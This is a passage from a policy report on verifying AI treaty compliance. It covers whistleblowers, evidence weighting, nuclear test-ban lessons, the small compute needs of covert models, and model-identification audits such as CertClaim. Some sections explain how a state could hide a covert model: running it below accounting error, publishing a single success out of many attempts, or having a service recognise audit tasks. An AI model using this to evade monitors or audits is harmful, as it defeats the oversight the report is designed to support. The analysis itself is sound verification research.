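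Fixed training limits also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for two years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes nine times as many operations today. The draft restricts research into better training methods partly for this reason. If those restrictions failed, the parties might have to lower the training limit even as their checks improved.

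The order in which a treaty relaxes its limits matters because some changes are easier to reverse than others. If the treaty allowed faster connections or less frequent wiping and the new checks proved inadequate, the parties could restore the old rules. Allowing larger training runs would be harder to undo, because a state could copy and hide the resulting model files and still have them after the parties restored the limit.

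## The case that people and partial evidence are enough

A state can hide a model file from inspectors, but not from the people who trained the model, copied it or now run it. On one view, verification can therefore succeed by making cheating so risky that a government decides against it, even if a verifier may never be able to prove that a country has no covert model. An engineer's tip or an intercepted message can create that risk even if nobody can tell one chip's work from another's, so the argument that covert and permitted work look alike does little to weaken this view.

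These methods are also available early. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty signed before the technical tools are ready would have to rely on other means, such as inspectors and satellites. Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose depend mainly on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments already use all three to check compliance with laws or treaties, and none needs new hardware. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective all three are. The effectiveness of whistleblower programs, for example, depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

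### Who would know

Each kind of violation involves different people. Condensed, the list that Baker and colleagues give looks like this:

| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| False declaration | Engineers on the declared work, officials who order the deception, specialists who defeat the technical checks |
| Undeclared use of a declared cluster | Engineers on the hidden work, the same officials and specialists, and the cluster's managers |
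| Undeclared cluster | All these groups, plus builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and power, and finance and procurement staff |

Network taps and recomputation are useless at an undeclared site, but such a site needs the most accomplices, so testimony is most promising there. A false declaration needs fewer people, so the verifier depends more on recomputation to catch it.

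Large AI projects involve hundreds of staff. Public contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Suppose that each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 94% if 287 people know and just under 10% if ten know. A state that picked its ten for loyalty and watched them closely might cut each person's chance to 0.1%, which would lower the chance of any report to about 1%.

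A group that small might be able to run a finished model, so Baker and colleagues doubt that testimony would be a robust check on small deployments. The team that trained the model is a better source. If the state trained it before the treaty, hundreds of people may remember a model more capable than anything in the register, even if only ten know it is still in use. An interviewer could ask them what they worked on in the year before the treaty and compare their answers with the registered models. This would not work for a stolen model, whose developers live in another country.

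Automation is reducing the number of potential witnesses. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the contributor lists above may overstate how many people a future project would need. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still remain as leaders, data-center staff and overseers of AI systems. They also suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI systems used for engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this behavior, but whoever removed it would become another potential witness.

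### A safe way to report

Whistleblower programs have a good record in domestic law. Baker and colleagues estimate that tips contributed to at least $2 billion in fines by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023, and whistleblowers receive 10 to 30% of such fines. A treaty program is harder, because the violator may be the government that polices the whistleblower. An engineer who works under cameras, on a computer the state may have compromised, can't rely on encrypted messages.

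Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person visits. The treaty would oblige each party to send relevant employees to a building that the verifier secures, perhaps near their own offices. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had talked. Amazon's cloud business has around 100,000 employees, so the verifier would have to focus on the most relevant ones. A state might send impostors or leave out key people. To detect this, the verifier could check names against publications and social media, and test whether visitors know what someone in their job should know.

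An employee can help the verifier without knowing of any violation. Suppose a company declares that a certain team spent March adapting a listed model for customers. A team member who remembers a different project knows something that contradicts this. In the low-tech version of this check, the company loads the relevant declarations onto a guarded computer. The employee reads them while representatives of both sides are in the room but unable to see the screen. The verifier takes a hash of the file to confirm that the company made the same claims elsewhere.

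The parties would agree in advance on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a suspected violation but not hand over models, data or code. Rewards could tempt people to invent accusations, so the verifier would pay only for those it could confirm independently. Baker and colleagues also mention asylum, which may matter more than money to someone who has informed on their own government. Baker and colleagues are unsure whether any of these incentives would be enough against a state that worked hard to ensure secrecy and loyalty.

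### Interviews and espionage

Interviews can also expose people who don't want to report anything. Employees who describe the same month's work may contradict one another, and a group that agrees on a false story has to keep it consistent when asked questions it didn't expect. Better lie detectors would make interviews much more effective, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because they could be abused.

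Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries could benefit from the rivalry between larger ones, since the United States and China would each want to catch the other cheating. But an agency can rarely show its evidence without exposing the source, so other parties have to decide whether to believe an accusation from a rival of the accused.

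*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but fill the information environment with noise and disinformation, making human sources more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate. That could make human sources harder to reach.

The need to involve people can also protect the technical checks. A state that wanted to defeat a chip's security features would probably need hardware security specialists, and one academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. Secretly changing the design of a chip already in production would also be difficult because the change normally needs several layers of approval at the manufacturer.

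### Adding up weak evidence

None of these sources is likely to settle a case alone, but together they can be strong. Suppose a verifier starts out with a 5% belief that a country is running a covert model, which is odds of 1 to 19. Three signs then appear. A cluster uses more power than its declared work should need, an engineer describes a project that matches no declaration, and an intelligence agency intercepts a message about an unnamed AI program. Each sign is five times likelier if there is a violation than if there is none. If the signs are independent, the verifier multiplies the odds by five for each one:

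odds of a violation = (1 ÷ 19) × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 6.6 to 1

This is a probability of about 87%. After one sign it was 21%, and after two it was 57%.

Independence means that, among honest countries, those that show one sign are no more likely than the rest to show another, and that the same is true among violators. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose each sign appears in 50% of countries with a violation and 10% of honest ones, but 2% of honest countries have a secret military project, permitted by the treaty, that produces all three signs. Each sign alone is still five times as likely under a violation. All three together are only about six times as likely, because at least 2% of honest countries show them all, rather than the 0.1% that independence would imply. The probability of a violation given all three signs therefore falls from 87% to 24%.

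Several signs may also come from the same source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that the country had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. They relied heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. A verifier should therefore trace each report back to the person or instrument it came from before counting the reports as independent evidence.

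The absence of a sign is also evidence, though usually weaker. With the same figures, each sign is absent in 50% of violations and 90% of honest cases. If all three are absent and independent, the probability of a violation falls from 5% to 0.9%. But the signs may all be absent for the same reason. Suppose half of all violators are so careful that the signs appear no more often than in an honest country, while the other half are so careless that each sign appears 90% of the time. The absence of all three signs then lowers the probability only to 2.6%. Finding nothing in more sources would hardly lower it further, because the verifier has already ruled out most of the careless violators and can't distinguish the careful ones from honest countries. A covert deployment run by ten trusted people probably belongs in the careful group.

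Chip smuggling suggests how much partial evidence can miss. Indictments and investigative reporting account for less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China. They amply showed that smuggling was happening, but they give little reason to assume that investigators would find any particular shipment. There may be only one covert model, so a verifier who misses it would have no others to find.

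### The nuclear test ban

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) warns that states might agree on rules for AI but be unable to make a treaty because they could not verify compliance. Something close to this happened with nuclear tests. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious shocks. Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The two governments also disagreed about other things, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover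 underground tests.

A simple calculation suggests that better seismology would have helped more than the extra inspections. Suppose a country has 100 unexplained shocks in a year and one of them is a nuclear test. If inspectors choose sites at random, seven inspections have a 7% chance of finding it, and three have a 3% chance. If seismologists could explain all but ten of the shocks, the chances would be 70% and 30%. Three inspections with good seismology would be over four times as effective as seven without it.

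Seismologists did get better at telling explosions from earthquakes. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, whereas an explosion pushes outward in every direction. An explosion usually produces weaker waves along the surface than an earthquake whose waves through the Earth's interior are equally strong. Depth is another clue, because many earthquakes begin far deeper than anyone can drill. For smaller events, seismologists learned to compare two types of high-frequency waves at stations closer to the source. Seismologists from different political blocs also tested monitoring methods together. Daley notes that an international group of scientific experts spent two decades working on concepts that later entered the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

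That treaty, which has not entered into force, has a monitoring network that combines several kinds of evidence. In 2006, seismic stations in many countries recorded North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. Earthquakes can produce similar seismic signals but not radioactive xenon, so the two kinds of evidence together were far more convincing than two seismic readings.

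The 1996 treaty also had to deal with permitted activity that resembles a violation. Mining companies set off large chemical explosions, which seismometers also record. Under the treaty, states are asked to voluntarily report any single chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more, in advance if possible. The report gives the explosion's place, time and purpose, and the amount and type of explosive. Analysts can then match the signal to a declared blast instead of treating it as suspicious.

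An AI treaty could use the same idea for events that would otherwise set off many sensors at once, such as a software update across a whole cluster or the start of a new group of chips. If the operator announced the time and the expected change, the verifier could dismiss alarms that fitted the notice and concentrate on the rest. A dishonest state could use a notice as cover. But a nuclear explosion disguised as a mining blast may release radioactive gas, and inspectors would know from the notice exactly where to look for it. A covert model leaves no comparable trace, so a notice about AI work is useful mainly if the operator also keeps records that the verifier can recompute.

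### How much certainty is enough

The test-ban debate lasted for decades partly because opponents could always describe a way to cheat. One method was to explode a bomb in a very large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. Daley stresses that the effect was real but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces such a project would leave. Opponents assumed conditions that would make cheating easier, while supporters emphasized how hard the operation would be.

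Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They recognize that this gets harder for governments as the possible consequences of a technology grow. American planners never lost their fear of a Soviet first strike. In AI, the comparable fears are of a rogue superintelligence or a rival that crosses an important threshold first. For covert models, a worst-case standard would require proof that no copy is running anywhere. None of the methods described so far can prove this, so a government that insisted on proof would have to reject every treaty and would then know even less about what its rivals were doing.

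A lower standard works best when a violation must continue for a long time to be useful. If a verifier has a 10% chance of discovering a covert model each year, a state that uses it for five years has a 41% chance of being caught, while a state that needs it for only three months has less than a 3% chance.

The main objection to accepting partial evidence is that three months might be enough for a state to gain a decisive advantage. Daley considers the possibility that a large lead in AI would give a state such an advantage, and that it would last. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity and remaining vulnerable to each other, and an AI race might offer no such basis for restraint. Discovering a forbidden training run after the state has finished and copied the model, Daley writes, "provides information, not a warning". If the model was trained before the treaty,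 it is already too late to catch the training run, and the verifier can act only while the model is in use.

Deterrence also weakens in this case, because it depends on what a state stands to lose from being caught. A state that expects a decisive advantage may think nobody could punish it afterward, so even a high chance of detection would not deter it unless detection came early. People and partial evidence are therefore a reasonable basis for a treaty as long as covert models offer a useful but limited advantage, but a poor one if a model could change the balance of power within weeks. Governments may disagree about which situation they are in. Daley adds that a leader that expects its advantage to last would have little reason to accept monitoring.

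### Responding to an ambiguous finding

A verifier that relies on partial evidence will often arrive at a probability, such as 24% or 57%, that is too high to ignore but too low to justify an accusation. Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses.

The mildest response is to ask for an explanation. Arms-control treaties have sometimes set up permanent commissions where experts from both sides settle such questions before they become public disputes. An event in August 1997 shows why such commissions are needed. Seismometers recorded a small shock in the Russian Arctic around the time American intelligence had seen activity at the nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya, and some US officials suspected a test. Closer analysis placed the shock under the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometers from the site. Seismologists concluded that it was probably an earthquake, and the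 activity at the site had a separate, innocent cause.

Asking a state about covert AI use warns it, and a covert model is easy to delete or move. The verifier should therefore secure the existing hashes, meter logs and camera footage before asking.

If the explanation is unconvincing, the verifier can inspect more closely. It might interview more people from one team, recompute a larger sample of one cluster's records or send inspectors to a particular building. The IAEA does something similar when it has a nuclear plant measure its whole inventory again. This is slow and expensive, and the expense gives honest operators a reason to keep good records. If doubt remains, the parties could allow more intrusive checks, such as letting the tests in the isolated facility release more than a yes or no, or having selected employees of the declaring party look through its records. As a last step,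 the verifier's own inspectors could read the code, which would sacrifice confidentiality.

In extreme cases the verifier could demand that the party switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues use a price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one of their estimates. At that price, a week's halt would cost about $3.4 million for 10,000 chips and $168 million for a campus with 500,000, not counting the harm to customers. The smaller sum is modest for a dispute between major powers, so a halt may be easier to justify for one suspicious cluster than for a whole company. A halt only stops computing that the verifier knows about. If a witness reports that a covert model exists but does not know where it runs, switching off declared clusters may achieve nothing.

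Baker and colleagues' final option is a partial penalty, or a full one imposed with some probability, when the evidence stays ambiguous. Without such penalties, a state could commit many small violations, each too uncertain to punish, that together amount to a large one. But they would sometimes fall on an honest state, which might then leave the treaty. The parties would be more likely to tolerate these mistakes if they had agreed on the scale of penalties and the evidence needed for each before any state came under suspicion.

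## How little computing a covert model needs

Compute accounting, random sampling and testimony all work better against a large covert deployment than a small one. The 5,000-chip deployment in the earlier comparisons was only an illustration. Whether accounting can expose a covert model depends on how the number of chips the model needs compares with the error in the accounts.

A copy of a model, in what follows, means one run of it working on its own task. A single set of weights in memory can serve thousands of copies, because the operator processes their requests together. The number of chips therefore depends on how fast the copies write:

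chips needed = copies running × tokens per second per copy ÷ tokens per second per chip

### A thousand copies and a million

Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-R1. One test allows at most 15 milliseconds between tokens, so each copy writes about 67 tokens a second. Under that limit, a rack of 72 GB300 chips produced about 260,000 tokens a second, or 3,600 per chip. A thousand copies would write 67,000 tokens a second, which would take about 19 chips.

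A slower service needs fewer chips because the operator can process more requests at once. With up to 80 milliseconds allowed between tokens, or at least 12.5 tokens a second for each copy, the GB300 reached about 7,000 tokens a second. In a preview result, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips reached about 9,100 tokens a second at the faster speed.

| Chip and speed of each copy | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
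|---|---|---|
| GB300, 12.5 tokens a second | 2 chips | 1,800 chips |
| GB300, 67 tokens a second | 19 chips | 18,500 chips |
| Vera Rubin, 67 tokens a second | 7 chips | 7,400 chips |

The smallest of these numbers are theoretical, since the weights and each copy's working data must also fit in memory. But inference can be efficient without a large data center. A single server with eight B200 chips produced about 56,000 tokens a second in the slower test, enough for almost 4,500 copies.

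A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a million copies at the faster speed would need around 46,000 H100-equivalents. The leading developers' current models may need considerably more computing per token than DeepSeek-R1. If a covert model needed ten times as much, a million copies would take 185,000 GB300s, or about 460,000 H100-equivalents, and a thousand copies would take fewer than 200 GB300s.

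Long tasks make estimates of the computing needed uncertain in both directions. An agent that has worked for hours must keep a long record in memory, so each chip can serve fewer copies. But the agent also needs less computing while it waits for programs to finish, because it writes nothing during that time.

The required speed can matter even more. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*, a benchmark of a newer model on coding tasks, each chip handled about 72,000 tokens a second when each user received 50 tokens a second, but only 4,400 when each user received 200. These totals apparently include the text the model reads, so they can't be used in the formula, but the sixteenfold difference suggests that a state that can accept slow output could manage with far fewer chips.

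For comparison, a 1% error in the national accounts equals 290,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 40,000 in China. A 6% error, which Dean and Larsen project for company accounts, would equal about 1.7 million and 240,000. The Chinese figures may be too low. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that cites Epoch AI, puts China's share of the world's AI computing at 15% rather than the 10% used here, which would make both Chinese figures 50% larger.

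### Breaking into a network for $168

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports the measured cost of one possible covert use. Zero Energy is a simulated company network and the hardest cyber test the institute has built. Unlike earlier versions, it had no weakness deliberately left for the model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure.

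OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. A state running its own covert model would have no reason to keep the safeguards on, so the result is a better guide to what a state could do. Other conditions also made the test easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

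SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 chip costs a large cloud company $2.26 an hour to own and a renter $4.25. The $168 would therefore pay for about 74 chip-hours for the owner or 40 for the renter. If the $168 includes OpenAI's profit, the actual number of chip-hours is lower. Even 74 chip-hours is only about five chips running for the length of the median run.

One percent of China's computing for a month would be enough for about 155,000 such operations. Keeping accounts for a smaller group of chips would not help much, because even a single rack of 72 chips has 51,840 chip-hours in a month, and 1% of that is enough for seven operations.

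A state running just one operation might not be able to share its chips so efficiently. If it set aside a whole rack for 15.4 hours, it would use about 1,100 chip-hours, or 2% of the rack's monthly capacity. Accurate accounts of the rack's use might reveal this. The same chip-hours would be 0.015% of a 10,000-chip cluster's monthly capacity.

A real campaign would also need more computing than a test. Suppose a state attacked 1,000 networks in a month and needed ten attempts at each. At 74 chip-hours an attempt, the campaign would keep about 1,030 chips busy, equal to roughly 2,600 H100s. It would take up about a tenth of a cluster of 10,000 such chips, so a verifier with good accounts for the cluster could notice it, but it would use less than a tenth of the 1% margin for China as a whole. If active defenders raised the computing needed for a single operation 100-fold, that operation would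 still need only about ten chips for a month.

### A year of expert work in a month

The best available way to estimate how many tokens an AI agent will use on a scientific problem is from the time a human expert would need to solve it. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute compared expert time with token use on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models. Tasks that would take an expert one minute took thousands of tokens, one-hour tasks took millions and one-week tasks took billions.

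The number of tokens therefore grows much faster than the human time. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, but the agent used about 1,000 times as many tokens. This corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 1.7:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^1.7

If the same rule held for longer tasks, a problem that takes an expert a year (50 working weeks) would need about 770 times as many tokens as a one-week task, or roughly a trillion. One copy writing 67 tokens a second would take more than 470 years to produce them. To finish in 30 days, a state would need about 5,800 copies working in parallel, which would fit on 107 GB300s, or about 270 H100-equivalents.

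This estimate extends the rule far beyond the tasks the institute measured and applies it to a different kind of work. The published token counts are also only orders of magnitude, so the estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. At the top of that range, the project would use about 2,700 H100-equivalents, or 0.07% of China's fleet. Some problems may not divide well among thousands of copies. Those would take longer but use fewer chips, so the work would be no easier to find in the accounts.

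Models can solve some tasks only with a lot of computing. The AI Security Institute found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But a GB300 can generate 50 million tokens in under four hours, so a state could keep trying after many failures.

According to The Decoder, the institute found that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and makes little difference when feedback is missing or delayed. Many scientific and engineering problems allow such checks, but a military or diplomatic plan may get no real test until someone carries it out. A state using a covert model for planning might therefore gain little by running it on thousands of chips, and so have no reason to run a deployment large enough to show up in the accounts.

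### Automated AI research

A state could also use a covert model to develop better AI. This would take far more computing, because the model would need chips for its experiments as well as for its own inference.

Outsiders know little about how much of their computing companies use internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a significant information gap about internal deployment, which it defines as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. Dean and Larsen count coding agents, evaluations and the practice attempts of reinforcement learning as internal inference, but the shares in their disclosure are only illustrative.

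A leading company's total computing gives a rough upper figure for what a covert model needs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of that went to inference, which leaves around 850,000 for research and training. A covert program of that size would take up 21% of China's fleet, so it should show up even in accounts with a 6% error. It would take up only 2.9% of the US fleet, which is less than that error.

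A less ambitious program could be much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 400,000 at the end of 2024, for customers and research combined. A program with 100,000 would use 2.5% of China's fleet or 0.3% of America's. It would also have better algorithms and more capable AI researchers than OpenAI had in 2023.

How much computing a state must hide depends on whether the treaty allows AI research. If the treaty bans new training, the experiments are also violations, and they are so large that accounting and training detectors have a good chance of exposing them. If it allows some research, the state could declare the experiments and conceal only the model that designs them. The hidden computing would then fall from hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents to 46,000 for a million copies of a model like DeepSeek-R1, or about 460 for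 ten thousand copies.

### Which uses accounting could expose

The shares below can be compared directly with errors of 1% and 6%. All the uses last a month.

| Covert use | H100-equivalents | Share of Chinese fleet | Share of US fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cyber operation | Less than 1 | Far below 0.001% | Far below 0.001% |
| One scientific problem (a year of expert work) | 270 | 0.007% | 0.001% |
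| 10,000 cyber attempts | 2,600 | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 1 million copies | 46,000 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| AI research on OpenAI's 2025 scale | 850,000 | 21% | 2.9% |

At an error of 6%, national accounts could expose only the largest research program, and only in China. At 1%, they could also expose that program in the United States, and a million copies would be slightly above the margin in China. If the 1% is a standard error, however, the plutonium formula gives higher thresholds of about 130,000 H100-equivalents in China and 950,000 in the United States. The million copies would then fall below the Chinese threshold, and a research program as large as OpenAI's would fall just below the American one.

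Separate accounts for each cluster would work better. A million copies would fill almost two clusters of 10,000 GB300s, which is too much to pass off as idle time and faults. A state could spread the work over many sites, but then more managers and engineers would have to know about it. The scientific problem is borderline even within one cluster, since it needs 107 chips, about 1% of the cluster's 10,000.

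More accurate meters would not be enough to detect the small uses in a country's total computing. To notice the scientific problem in China's total, a verifier would have to account for all but 0.007% of the country's computing. That is about three minutes per chip in a month, less time than many faults and restarts would take.

Recomputing random samples could be more effective, provided the covert work ran in declared data centers and left records. If the verifier sampled by computing time, the earlier formula implies that about 44,000 checks in China, or 320,000 in the United States, would give a 95% chance of catching the scientific problem. The same chance of catching a single cyber operation in China would take about 46 million checks. A witness, an intercepted message or evidence from the victim's network would be more likely to expose an operation that small.

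Smaller and more efficient models will lower all these figures. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open model, got as far through a simulated attack as a leading model released less than seven months earlier. The Decoder reports that open models cost a fraction as much to run.

### Measurements that would narrow the ranges

Throughput figures for the most capable models are probably the easiest missing information to obtain. Developers know how many tokens a chip produces at different speeds and with long working records. A treaty could require them to register these figures along with the weights, and the verifier could confirm the figures on trusted chips. A covert model might be larger than any registered one, but the verifier could at least start from current figures rather than a benchmark of DeepSeek-R1.

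Evaluators could report chip-hours and tokens as well as dollars, since a price also reflects discounts and profit. A version of Zero Energy with active defenders would show how much more computing a realistic operation needs. This would help estimate the size of a campaign, but it would hardly change the conclusion about a single operation. An operation would exceed 1% of China's monthly computing only if the estimate of 74 chip-hours were too low by a factor of more than 100,000.

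For scientific work, the useful measurement is the computing used per solved problem, including all failed attempts. A successful run may use little computing even if the developer tried hundreds of other problems or approaches first. Evaluators would also need results on tasks that take people months, because the trillion-token estimate depends on a rule measured on much shorter tasks.

The amount of computing a covert model needs varies most for AI research, where the most important unknown is how much additional copies of a model speed up the work. Disclosures like those Dean and Larsen propose would show how much computing companies use for internal inference and how much for experiments. Developers could then compare the speed of research with a thousand, ten thousand and a million copies, while keeping the computing for experiments fixed. If most of the benefit comes from the first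 ten thousand copies, a state would need to hide only about 185 chips. If research keeps getting faster up to a million copies, the state would have a reason to use 18,500 chips, which a verifier would be much more likely to find.

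## Whether results reveal the model behind them

A covert model that attacks one network or solves one scientific problem may use too little computing to show up in any account of computing use. The state that owns it will still want to use the results, and other states may see some of them. Could they work out from those results that the state has an undeclared model?

### From a result to a model

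The verifier has to compare how likely the result was with and without a covert model:

strength of the evidence = chance of the result with a covert model ÷ chance of the result by permitted means alone

Permitted resources include every listed model, any amount of computing and any number of skilled people. A result is strong evidence of covert AI use only if the best combination of these would probably have failed to produce it and a stronger model would probably have succeeded.

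Suppose a covert model would solve a certain problem 90% of the time, while the best listed model has a one-in-1,000 chance on each attempt. If the state made only one attempt, the solution is 900 times as likely with the covert model, and a verifier's belief in a violation should rise from 5% to 98%. But the state could have let the listed model try 1,000 times and published only the success. At least one of those attempts would succeed 63% of the time, so the solution is only 1.4 times as likely with the covert model, and the verifier's belief should rise only to 7%. Outsiders who see only the solution don't know how many attempts the state made.

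Repeated attempts help less when the state can't easily recognize a success, as with a diplomatic strategy. A brilliant strategy would therefore be harder to explain as the result of many attempts, although outsiders would also find it harder to judge how brilliant it was.

The problem must also have the right difficulty. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The gold-medal scores were therefore little evidence of whether the new models were stronger than the old ones.

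### Two routes to part of a proof

A result from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to rule out permitted means. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with a quantity such as its speed becoming infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can, along with a version for the proof checker Lean.

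OpenAI used an unreleased model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* that as many as 10,000 sub-agents worked on the problem at once. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the sub-agents finished about 88 hours after the first ones started.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had meanwhile reached an almost identical solution to one part of the problem. They had worked on it for most of a year, starting from an approach two other mathematicians had pioneered, and made rapid progress in August with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If a state had published only that part, a verifier could not have told whether it came from a much stronger model or from experts using weaker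 ones. The complete proof would have been better evidence of a stronger model, but nobody knows how long Buckmaster and Alpöge would have needed to finish it.

The origin of OpenAI's approach is also in dispute. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a group of famous problems that includes this one. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the sessions in which he and Alpöge had entered their drafts. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but that it did not answer his question about training. A hint about which approach works can make a problem much easier, so a verifier would need to know what ideas a state had access to, including any it had stolen.

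### Models known from their owners' announcements

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same unreleased model. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking mode. Nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent.

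Outsiders knew which model had written the papers because OpenAI told them. The number of papers would have made people suspicious anyway, but if the same results had been spread over several years and many authors, they might have passed for ordinary progress. The papers also don't show how much better the model was than those already on sale. The model tried 4,000 problems and produced about one family of results for every 11. To interpret that rate, a verifier would have to give the best listed model the same problems and the same amount of computing.

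There were other cases like this. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) disclosed that the company had run an internal model on ten research-level problems. Later that year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. Finding the solutions took tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for its Sol model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Paying customers could then do work that had required an unreleased model in the summer, so a verifier who took a few months to investigate a surprising result might find that it no longer looked surprising.

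A verifier also cannot safely extrapolate from past progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was ahead of the earlier trend and five points above the previous record, or about four months' progress at the old rate. A verifier who took any score above the trend as a sign of a covert model would have raised a false alarm over a model that Anthropic had openly released. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

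### Faster and cheaper cyberattacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had shown "a marked rise" since September. Victims can study how an attacker got in, but CyberScoop's account of the findings suggests that they would have learned little about any particular model from these attacks. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

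An attacker can get speed and persistence by running more copies of an ordinary model, so neither is good evidence of a stronger one. An entirely new method of attack would be better evidence, but the verifier would still have to consider whether human specialists found it, or whether a listed model found it after many failures, especially since a single AI break-in can cost so little. The verifier would also have to establish which state was responsible before asking which model it used.

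### Testing a service's answers

If investigators can question a model directly, they have a better chance of identifying it. Researchers have developed tests for customers who suspect that a company is charging them for one model and running a cheaper one. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for coding agents, which read, edit and run code for their users.

The test is whether the service runs the named model in one of several authorized configurations. An honest company may turn the model's step-by-step reasoning on or off, or add its own instructions, and either change can alter the answers more than switching to a slightly different model would. When an honest service turned reasoning off, three older tests wrongly flagged it every time.

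CertClaim first records the named model at work in each authorized configuration. The auditor then gives the suspect service similar coding tasks and measures, among other things, how the agent moves between inspecting, editing and testing code. To compare the service with one configuration, the test pools the two sets of measurements and repeatedly shuffles them into new groups. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it. The share of shuffles that do so gives a p-value for that configuration. The test combines the p-values from its different kinds of evidence, corrects for their number, and rejects the company's claim only if:

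the largest p-value across all authorized configurations ≤ 0.05

This rule limits false accusations to 5% for any honest service that stays in one authorized configuration. Lu and colleagues tried the test in 18 settings with 44 models. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, it caught 97% of substitutes on average. It did worst with blends of a model and its predecessor, which behave almost like the original.

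The auditor must choose the tasks, control the software through which the agent works, and obtain genuine samples from the named model, either from public weights or from the developer's own service. The service being audited must also not recognize the audit. Given ten leaked audits as examples, a simple text classifier recognized at least 99.6% of audits that used artificial tasks, but at most 1.1% of those based on new problems from real software projects.

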